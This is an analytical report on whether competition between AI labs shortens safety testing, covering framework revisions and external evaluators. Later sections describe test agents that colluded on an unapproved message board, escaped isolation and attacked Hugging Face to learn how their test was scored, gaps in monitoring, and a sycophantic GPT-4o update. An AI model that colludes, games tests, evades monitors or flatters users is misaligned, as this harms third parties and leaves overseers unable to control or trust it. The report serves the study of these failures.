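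If Anthropic releases models at the same intervals as before, each one now improves on the last by about twice as much as it used to. The same testing schedule then has to cover twice as much change, so the safety margin shrinks, as in the first section's example. AI might also speed up testing, which would offset some of this, since evaluators can use the same AI tools as Anthropic's researchers. METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though it considered that figure very uncertain.

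METR also had doubts about the main estimate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) ("Anthropic has not put the brakes on AI") reports that METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times the old pace. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it could exaggerate the real improvement. Progress may also have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, the period used for comparison. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic used to trail OpenAI on Epoch AI's index, so some of its acceleration could be catching up.

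Readers cannot resolve these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up. The second reason is also a safety argument, but both come from competition between labs, which made an outside safety assessment less useful to the public.

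METR's study took 11 weeks, more than 25 times as long as Apollo had with GPT-6 Astra, but it had more to cover because it examined a whole company's research. Two more of Anthropic's internal models finished training in roughly the same period.

### Is testing getting shorter?

OpenAI probably tested GPT-4 for much longer than GPT-4o or o3. Several sources support this, the gap is large, and OpenAI did not dispute it in its reply. Whether testing has become shorter since 2025 is less clear. Apollo's three days with GPT-6 Astra seem to fit the trend, but they cover only one external evaluator's work, while GPT-4's six months probably cover the whole process. OpenAI's own staff worked on Astra's safeguards for longer than three days.

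More frequent releases could explain part of the fall. R&D World (2026) cites one tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's major releases at about 170 days in 2023 and 49 days in 2026. If each release is a smaller step, it may need less testing. As a rough calculation, suppose that testing time should be proportional to the gap. GPT-4's six months would then become

180 × 49/170 ≈ 52 days

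This could justify a cut to about seven weeks, but not to a few days. If progress is also twice as fast, as METR found at Anthropic, the step is twice as large and the figure rises to 104 days. The proportional rule is crude, because labs can save time by reusing old tests, and even a small step can take a model past a dangerous threshold. Still, smaller steps alone don't seem to explain the whole change at OpenAI, and the rest must come from automation, lower standards or both.

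The public record also overrepresents short testing periods. Journalists write about testers who complain, and evaluators mention their time limits when those limits weaken their conclusions. An evaluator that had enough time has little reason to report it. If nine evaluators tested a model for a month and a tenth tested it for three days, but only the tenth mentioned its schedule, anyone relying on published figures would think that testing took three days.

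Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that external evaluators often have little time, limited access to models and limited information, which can make their evaluations less rigorous. This suggests that Apollo's experience was not an isolated case, but it does not establish whether evaluators had more time in the past.

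Labs cannot be compared on how long they test their models, because the testing dates are missing. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released models within a short period in November 2026, as Mowshowitz describes. Dates would have shown which of them tested longest under the same competitive pressure, but without them, a lab that spent a month on safety looks the same as one that spent a weekend. Confirmation that an evaluation took place does not fill the gap. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) records that METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, before its release, but that alone does not show how thorough the evaluation could be.

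The date when training ended is limited evidence of how long a model was tested. One of the internal models that METR examined at Anthropic had finished training in July 2026 and was still unreleased in early November. Anthropic could have tested it for three months, or used it for research for most of that time. To establish a trend, labs would have to publish when each evaluator started and finished, which version it had, and what changed afterwards, for every model, including those whose tests went smoothly.

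### Thirty days for the US government

Governments can set a testing period that does not depend on each lab's schedule. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the US government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. R&D World describes this as a reduction from the 90 days discussed earlier. The order applies to models with advanced cyber abilities, which officials identify with a classified test, and leaves the exact definition to the administration.

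The government gave up two thirds of the testing time in the 90-day proposal, but 30 days would still be much longer than the three Apollo had. In that time, an evaluator could find a flaw, wait for the lab to fix it and attack the new version, which AISI could not do with GPT-5.5. The testing period also ends when the lab gives the model to its partners, so there may be more time before the general public can use it.

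A 30-day testing period fits the labs' release schedules much better than a 90-day one. A lab that releases a model every 49 days could give the government 30 days with each and never have two under review at once. With 90 days, it would have almost two under review on average, and each would be nearly two releases out of date by the end of its review unless the lab slowed its releases. The 90-day period would therefore be a burden for the lab, though it may not be longer than testers need.

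R&D World links the order to competition with China. Trump wanted to keep American labs close to the government without slowing them down, while Chinese companies were releasing cheap models that anyone could download. If that explains the shorter period, competition between countries can reduce a safety margin just as competition between companies can. The evidence for this motive is thin, and officials may instead have decided that 30 days were enough for cyber tests.

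The European Union has not set a number. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further than either government. In November 2026, he called for rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

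The American order is voluntary, and "up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a lab that gives the government ten days, or none, breaks no rule. If a lab gives the full 30 days while its rivals give ten, it releases its model almost three weeks later than it could have.

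## How labs' written safety commitments have changed

The leading labs publish safety frameworks, which are policies stating which safeguards they require at each level of capability. Outsiders rarely learn how long a lab tested a model, but they can compare a revised framework with the earlier version. Changes in the wording are firmer evidence than an anonymous complaint about a deadline, although the reason a lab gives for a change may not be its only one.

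### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, divided models into AI Safety Levels and promised stronger safeguards at each higher level. In the original text, quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its ability to follow its safety procedures. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless Anthropic's safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

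Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the pledge and has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Its promise to pause therefore depends on its lead, as the leader's safety does in Armstrong's race. The median top-ranked model on Epoch AI's index has held first place for only about seven weeks, so a lab may seldom have a lead it considers significant.

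Anthropic explains the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July and keeps the new structure. The old policy promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now argues that society should care about the total risk from all developers' models. It says that if it stopped while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It calls this a collective action problem, the same term Askell and colleagues used in 2019. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, so it changed the policy because of what it expected rivals to do.

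The old pledge was never completely firm, because Anthropic could rewrite its policy and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. But stopping used to be the default, and Anthropic would have had to justify an exception. An April 2026 revision clarified that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should, but does not require it to.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes another justification for the change in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to add very costly safeguards or even pause if a model reached a higher capability threshold, so it had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one. A strict rule can make a lab less honest about its models if the lab also decides when the rule applies.

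The timing fits this account. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out and that it relied on more subjective judgements than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required Anthropic to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on those risks anyway, so it was not avoiding that work. But the more expensive requirements were also getting closer, and the timing fits equally well with Anthropic no longer wanting to be bound by them.

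### What Anthropic promises whatever its rivals do

The current policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do to keep catastrophic risk low. The difference varies with the danger:

| What a model could do | Anthropic's own plan | What every developer should be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve its ASL-3 protections | The model doesn't make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
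| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers on the likeliest threats | The same, even for well-funded teams |
| Automate AI research or greatly speed it up | Research ambitious security measures, log all critical development work, assess alignment and publish externally reviewed risk reports | Neither the most capable states nor malicious employees gain significant help, and the model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

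In the first row, Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard on its own. In the other two, the differences between the last two columns are safety margins that Anthropic considers necessary but does not promise to maintain on its own. For example, it says the industry standard would probably require security that can resist most attacks by leading state hackers, but it commits itself only to projects that explore how to reach unprecedented levels of security.

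The threshold in the third row may soon matter. One way to reach it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration. METR roughly estimates that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. But the policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research.

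### Smaller changes in both directions

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, and several of the smaller revisions made it stricter.

| Revision | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Longest interval between evaluations rises from three months to six | Looser |
| March 2025 | New threshold for models that could help moderately resourced state weapons programmes | Stricter |
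| May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| February 2026 | Pledge to pause removed, regular risk reports introduced | Both |
| April 2026 | An outside trust can request external reviews of the risk reports and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |

Anthropic had a reasonable argument for extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It had completed one round three days late, and said the extra time had allowed better tests. A six-month interval would avoid rushed, lower-quality work. But models also improve more in six months than in three, so a dangerous ability has longer to develop unnoticed.

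Anthropic's first policy mentioned a safety buffer, under which tests should give enough warning to leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. In the same 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that its tests in one area were not designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. It used rough predictions instead and noted the problem in the new policy. It blamed the state of the science, not competitors, and there is no obvious reason to doubt this.

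The May 2025 change is harder to defend. Anthropic called it a minor revision of a footnote, but it narrowed an ASL-3 security requirement eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model that had to meet that requirement.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found that Anthropic had broken another promise when it released Claude Opus 4. In 2023, the company had committed to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3, including tests that would give early warning of the higher level. At the release, its policy contained general capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that it had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. The main list of revisions did not mention the promise's removal, but a marked-up copy linked from the same page showed it.

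Most of the stricter rules require Anthropic to define, report or let others review something, which takes staff time but rarely delays a model. The looser ones concern security, the frequency of tests and the obligation to stop. This fits the competitive argument, which predicts that a lab will keep commitments that are easy to meet and drop burdensome ones. It is only moderate evidence, because there have been so few revisions and at least one of the looser rules has a respectable safety reason.

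### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the risks had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

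Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's clause about rivals, and of a separate change that replaced mandatory tests for spreading disinformation with voluntary consideration of that risk. The disinformation change immediately reduced what OpenAI had to test, while the clause about rivals only described what it might do later.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a similar condition. Google wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta's 2025 framework took rivals into account less directly. It reserved its strictest response for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, which excludes a model if a competitor's model already enables the same outcome.

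OpenAI and Anthropic now address legal requirements in documents separate from their safety frameworks. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies parts of its approach to specific regulatory duties, and Anthropic's separate documents cover requirements including those of California's SB 53. A legal duty binds a lab whatever its rivals do, so the clauses about rivals matter most for safeguards that no law requires.

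OpenAI and Anthropic both make some safety commitments depend on what rivals do, but their defaults are opposite. Under OpenAI's 2025 clause, its requirements stay in force until a rival releases something less safe. Anthropic will follow its more ambitious industry-wide recommendations if it is confident that the other relevant developers are following them too. If every lab waits for the others to act, OpenAI's safeguards remain in place, but Anthropic's additional ones never take effect.

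### Should one lab's safeguards depend on another's?

A lab that promises to stop no matter what its rivals do gives them no reason to slow down, because they can keep going knowing that one competitor will drop out. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, when the danger is moderate, two firms hold back only because each would respond if the other sped up. A conditional promise can give rivals the same reason to hold back, provided that it also commits the lab to being careful when they are.

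A careful lab that drops out also loses influence. It can no longer study the most capable models, and its customers and investors may move to a company that takes fewer precautions. Stopping alone still has some benefit, since one lab's restraint achieved a little over a quarter of what a common rule did in Gan's model. But the model omits Anthropic's main worry, the loss of the careful lab's safety research.

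The argument for conditional safeguards works better for misuse than for loss of control. Someone who wants help with a biological weapon will look for the model with the weakest safeguards. If one lab has already released such a model, a second with equally weak safeguards adds little to the danger. Misaligned systems, by contrast, are dangerous wherever they are. If each of five labs runs an independent 2 percent risk of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one of them does so is

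1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent

One lab's carelessness does not make another's harmless. Each of the five labs could still say that its own 2 percent did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Critics also worry that these clauses let every lab cite the others as its reason for reducing safeguards. Suppose two labs both score 80 on a scale of safeguards, and each may reduce its own to just above the other's. If they measure each other accurately, neither can reduce its safeguards. But labs cannot see most of what their rivals do, so suppose each underestimates the other by 10 points. The first lab thinks its rival is at 70 and drops to 71. The rival sees this as 61 and drops to 62. The first lab sees that as 52, so it can drop again. Both have followed their own rules, and each can truthfully name the other as its reason.

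OpenAI's promise to confirm rigorously that the risks have changed should make this kind of mistake less likely. But it would not help if a third lab actually released a model with a score of 40. The other two could then both drop to 41 without breaking any promise, and the least careful company would have set the level for everyone. The requirement to stay above the rival limits how far their scores can fall, but it doesn't require them to raise their scores again.

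### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

Labs also make promises about resources. In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*, he also indicated that the team had not received the computing power it was promised because the company was focused on new products. He then joined Anthropic's safety research team.

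The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed the pledge that August, but described it as at least 20 percent of the company's computing resources for "safety measures". The original pledge was to one team for one problem, and covered only the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

The two versions of the pledge can require very different amounts of computing power. Suppose a lab has 100 units a year in 2023 and triples that amount every year. A fifth of the 2023 amount is 20 units a year, or 0.7 percent of the 2,700 units it would have in 2026. A fifth of its 2026 total would be 540 units. The later wording therefore requires more computing power if it covers the same work. But if "safety measures" also includes filtering users' requests or training a model to follow instructions, a lab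 could reach 20 percent without giving anything to the research it originally promised to support.

Leike's account is first-hand, since he had led the team that was supposed to receive the computing power. To settle the disagreement, outsiders would need to know how OpenAI divided its chips and what it counted as safety. Leike blamed new products, not a particular competitor. Rivals make a company more eager to launch products, but a company without rivals also earns more from products than from alignment research.

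### Evaluators with employee-like access

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman made the same promise for OpenAI that day.

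Anthropic has come close to this with one evaluator. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms the company announced on 15 October. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly object to these redactions without revealing the redacted material.

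Anthropic has three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio is in the lowest, where evaluators work on a narrow question and need approval to publish. Even METR's terms leave room for disagreement, as Anthropic's redactions to the study of its pace showed.

OpenAI announced its own arrangements on 16 November, after reaching agreements with four organisations. Transluce and Goodfire study how AI models behave and how they work internally.

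| Assessor | Task | Length | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months | OpenAI pre-approves the staff it can interview |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Not stated | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
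| Goodfire | Model internals and problems during training | Not stated | Mainly reports to OpenAI's own researchers |

These assessments can still be valuable, because the assessors may see unreleased models, training data and monitoring records, and OpenAI cannot remove an Apollo finding simply because it is unfavourable. But Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the first job on Amodei's list.

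The assessors also can't read OpenAI employees' Slack messages. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before they can discuss anything substantial, which could discourage employees who have something uncomfortable to report.

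OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and they have a way to get official statements on what they learn informally. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He has a grievance, but he had also been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators, so he knew how such access worked. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, makes similar criticisms in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

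OpenAI presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord calls for independent assessments of safety controls, which is a much easier promise to keep than employee-like access. The programme falls well short of what Altman said in September, because it consists of short projects on agreed questions, whereas an employee can keep investigating a problem beyond the original question.

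Competition seems to have pushed labs both to weaken and to strengthen their safety commitments. Altman matched a rival's pledge within a day, though nobody had forced him to. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls such imitation a "race to the top" and says it often works through hiring. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His evidence is his own experience, but hiring could plausibly spread public promises this way because job candidates can see them.

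The details of evaluators' access are less visible, and rivalry gives labs a reason to be secretive. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic") explains that the company withholds its models' architecture partly because the evaluators may also work for other developers. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. These precautions against leaks are sensible, but they can also hide evidence an evaluator needs. By December, Mowshowitz had concluded that neither lab was providing full employee-like access, because both had intellectual property to protect.

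Amodei now wants a law requiring every leading developer to have embedded evaluators. The law could guarantee evaluators the same minimum access at each developer, so a lab would no longer have to offer less access than its rivals to protect its secrets.

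## Reported failures and how far competition explains them

Competition between labs explains an AI system's public failure only if the lab omitted or reduced a safety margin because of its rivals, and that margin would have prevented the harm. Critics often blame competition for such failures, but a failure may meet only some of these conditions. A lab may omit a test because nobody thought of it, or shorten one to beat a competitor when the full test would also have missed the problem.

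### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions in response on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

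OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers on several measures at once. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. This and the other changes each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited sycophancy.

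Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for model behaviour discourage sycophancy. Managers gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision OpenAI later called "the wrong call".

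OpenAI therefore lacked two safety margins: a test for a known risk and the caution to wait when experienced testers had doubts. The evidence that competition caused these failures is weak. OpenAI's review mentions no competitor or deadline. The launch came two weeks after the Financial Times report on rushed testing, but that report concerned o3 and tests for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in just under a year, or about one every ten weeks, so waiting two weeks to write a sycophancy test would have done it little harm. It seems to have trusted user data too much rather than run short of time.

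Competition may still have had an indirect effect, since a company that has to win users from rivals has a reason to train its model on what users like. But a company with no rivals also earns more when people enjoy its product. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which a company could do with or without rivals.

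Holding the update back would have prevented the harm, at least until someone investigated the testers' doubts. Running the same tests for longer probably would not have prevented it. OpenAI concluded that its user trial did not measure the right things, so doubling its length would mostly have produced more approval from users. A slower rollout would have limited the damage. Starting with 1 percent of users would have exposed about 5 million people a week to the sycophantic model instead of 500 million, though the warning signs might also have taken longer to appear.

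OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when user data look good. This is a safety margin because it obliges the company to withhold an update that its customers appear to want.

### A model without a system card

When xAI released Grok 4 in 2025, Boaz Barak, a Harvard professor working on safety at OpenAI, called the release "utterly reckless", according to The Vanguard's *Balancing Act*. He objected that xAI had published neither thorough safety evaluations nor a system card, which is a lab's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Barak worked for a competitor, but anyone could check whether xAI had published these documents.

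Outsiders could not check what xAI had done in private, so the missing system card does not prove that the lab had cut its testing.

The Vanguard attributes the problem to a conflict between speed and safety, but its evidence comes from OpenAI. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had just left that company, described a "three-horse race" against Google and Anthropic. His team had built Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in seven weeks, and the company had tripled its staff to more than 3,000 in a year. He also said that many people there worked on safety but most of their work was not published. His account suggests that a lab in a hurry can do safety work without publishing it, but it doesn't show whether xAI did.

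Competition gives a lab more reason to skip tests than to skip reporting the results, because writing a report takes staff time but need not delay the model. The main commercial reason to withhold a system card would be that the results might put off customers or help rivals. There is no evidence that xAI had such a reason, and it may simply have given the task a low priority.

A system card also prevents harm only indirectly. A lab may test more carefully if it has to publish what it did, and outsiders may notice a gap. OpenAI published system cards only for big launches, and it did not proactively announce the GPT-4o update because it expected the change to be subtle. If it had published a list of the tests it ran, a reader could have pointed out that none of them covered sycophancy.

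### Test agents that attacked a real company

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an internal research model that it did not plan to release. It gave the test tasks to AI agents, systems that can work on their own for long periods. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 communicated through an unapproved message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

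Some OpenAI staff had seen parts of the agents' behaviour, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that staff did not notice it for weeks. The following timeline combines OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with the company's longer technical report.

| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Did not escalate it clearly; leaders handling the July outage were unaware of the board's significance |
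| 27 June | A security alert, which they traced to the hacking test | Advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken over an internal service | Shut the service down, rebuilt it and resumed hacking tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's announcement that someone had broken in | Asked, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data were affected |
| 19–20 July | An alert about unusual activity | Stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face |

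The agents regained internet access on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

#### What was missing

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's written reasoning. It used them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its employees' work with coding agents, but not on these tests. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes the monitoring as inadequate, and OpenAI largely agrees. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

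This estimate probably overstates how much the monitors would have caught. OpenAI improved them after the incident, using what it had learned about how these agents behaved, so the version available in early July might have missed more. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and staff let the test continue after the security tool raised one on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in.

OpenAI also ran the tests without the safeguards its customers' models have. In later experiments, the instructions and software used in ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. But OpenAI left some safeguards off deliberately to measure the models' full ability, and a lab with no rivals would also have switched off the filters that block hacking. It would then have needed stronger isolation and closer monitoring to make up for the missing filters.

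More time before the restart on 7 July might have prevented the attack if staff had used it to find out what the agents had been doing. OpenAI fixed the problems it knew about, but the agents found another one within a day or so. The leaders in charge did not yet understand that agents had been working together, so an extra week spent on the same repairs might have changed nothing.

The choice of tasks was partly responsible for the cheating. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Removing them would have taken away most of the agents' reason to cheat, but it would also have weakened the test, because a task that every earlier model has failed may be impossible or may reveal a new ability. METR points out that impossible tasks are not always easy to identify, and that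 the test's developers had not meant to include any.

#### Slow responses

OpenAI did not realise that its agents were responsible until 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. In the meantime, the agents had moved on to OpenAI's own systems.

The timings in OpenAI's technical report suggest that a faster response could have stopped the tests before agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access credentials. On 19 July, an alert went off at 12:03 UTC, and the agents read the secrets at 14:43. Responders began to stop the tests at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, they would have stopped the tests at about 12:33, two hours before the agents read the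 secrets. They might have needed longer, because they first had to work out which tests had caused the alert.

Slow detection also delays warnings to other victims, who cannot change their passwords or look for damage until someone tells them. Moskovsky Komsomolets' *Руководитель службы безопасности ушел из-за проблем с ИИ* (2026) ("Head of safety quits over problems with AI"), citing The Guardian, reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activities. OpenAI was still reviewing past activity and sending notices in October, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

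OpenAI blames unclear responsibility and does not say that it had too few people on duty. It is now specifying which teams must respond, who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it. Competition may encourage a company to grow before it settles such questions, but settling them takes very little time compared with six weeks of extra testing.

#### The evidence of haste

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) provides the best evidence that OpenAI knowingly chose speed. Months before the attack, two employees told senior executives by email that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures. The New York Times saw messages from the exchange,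 which makes this stronger evidence than later recollection alone.

In this case, executives heard that a safety margin was missing and declined to add it, citing the schedule. They do not seem to have named a rival. Joshua Saxe, who runs technology at an AI security firm, told the Times that OpenAI had focused more on beating its competitors than on securing its infrastructure, but he was inferring this from outside the company. The link between the schedule and the attack is also incomplete, because the model that did most to drive the attack was a research prototype with no release date, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

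Haste did not make OpenAI faster. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and the company called the delays to its research significant. Fortune (2026) reports that one of its engineers said the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security". Suppose better monitoring would have taken two days to set up and an incident delays research by 60 days. The monitoring then saves time on average if it has more than a 1 in 30 chance of preventing an incident. Han and colleagues' model leaves out delays of this kind.

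### Incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

In the following weeks, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Frenkel and colleagues also name Google, and say that the systems at all three companies had acted without the companies' knowledge.

The public knows much less about these cases. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July. Checking a test's configuration takes little work, and a correct configuration would probably have kept the models away from real systems. Closer monitoring might also have revealed the problem sooner. But a configuration mistake is not evidence of competitive pressure unless someone shows that the staff would have checked more carefully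 with more time.

eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* cautions that the incidents at the various labs were not described as identical in severity or mechanism. They do have some features in common. All four labs were testing models that had recently become much better at hacking, and all four were competing with one another. Either could explain why the failures came so close together, and there is no leading lab outside the race to compare them with.

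Differences between the four companies are more informative. Obsolete argues that OpenAI's reckless decisions have to be understood in the context of its falling behind Anthropic. This fits the race models, in which a team that is behind takes greater risks. OpenAI also had the most known incidents, about a dozen in which its systems hacked or tried to hack an organisation. But Anthropic, which was supposedly ahead, had at least three victims, and Google had an incident despite its other sources of profit. The counts also depend on how hard each company looked and how much it disclosed, and OpenAI came under more pressure than the others to search its records.

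### Explanations that do not need a rival

Inexperience explains much of what happened at OpenAI, and a lab with plenty of time could have made the same mistake. The company calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. Its staff were used to dealing with security incidents and misbehaving models separately, but this attack involved both. The team that saw an agent using a message board in May was looking at odd behaviour, while the responders in July were looking at a break-in.

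Technical surprise is a weaker excuse. OpenAI had not expected hundreds of agents to cooperate. Outside suppliers also contributed to the problem by writing the impossible tasks and providing isolation software with flaws that nobody knew about. But OpenAI had known for a decade that models find unintended ways to score well. It later found that this model had earned rewards in training for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and that this had become more common as training went on. OpenAI could have discovered this earlier by examining the training records, which takes the kind of time and monitoring capacity that a safety margin provides.

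Several people blame weak internal controls. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project told the Times that this was in some sense "an OpenAI-specific problem", and cited poor security and sloppy training. Outside researchers had found other ways into the company's internal communications and code, and said that OpenAI at first ignored their warnings. These weaknesses were unrelated to the schedule for testing one model.

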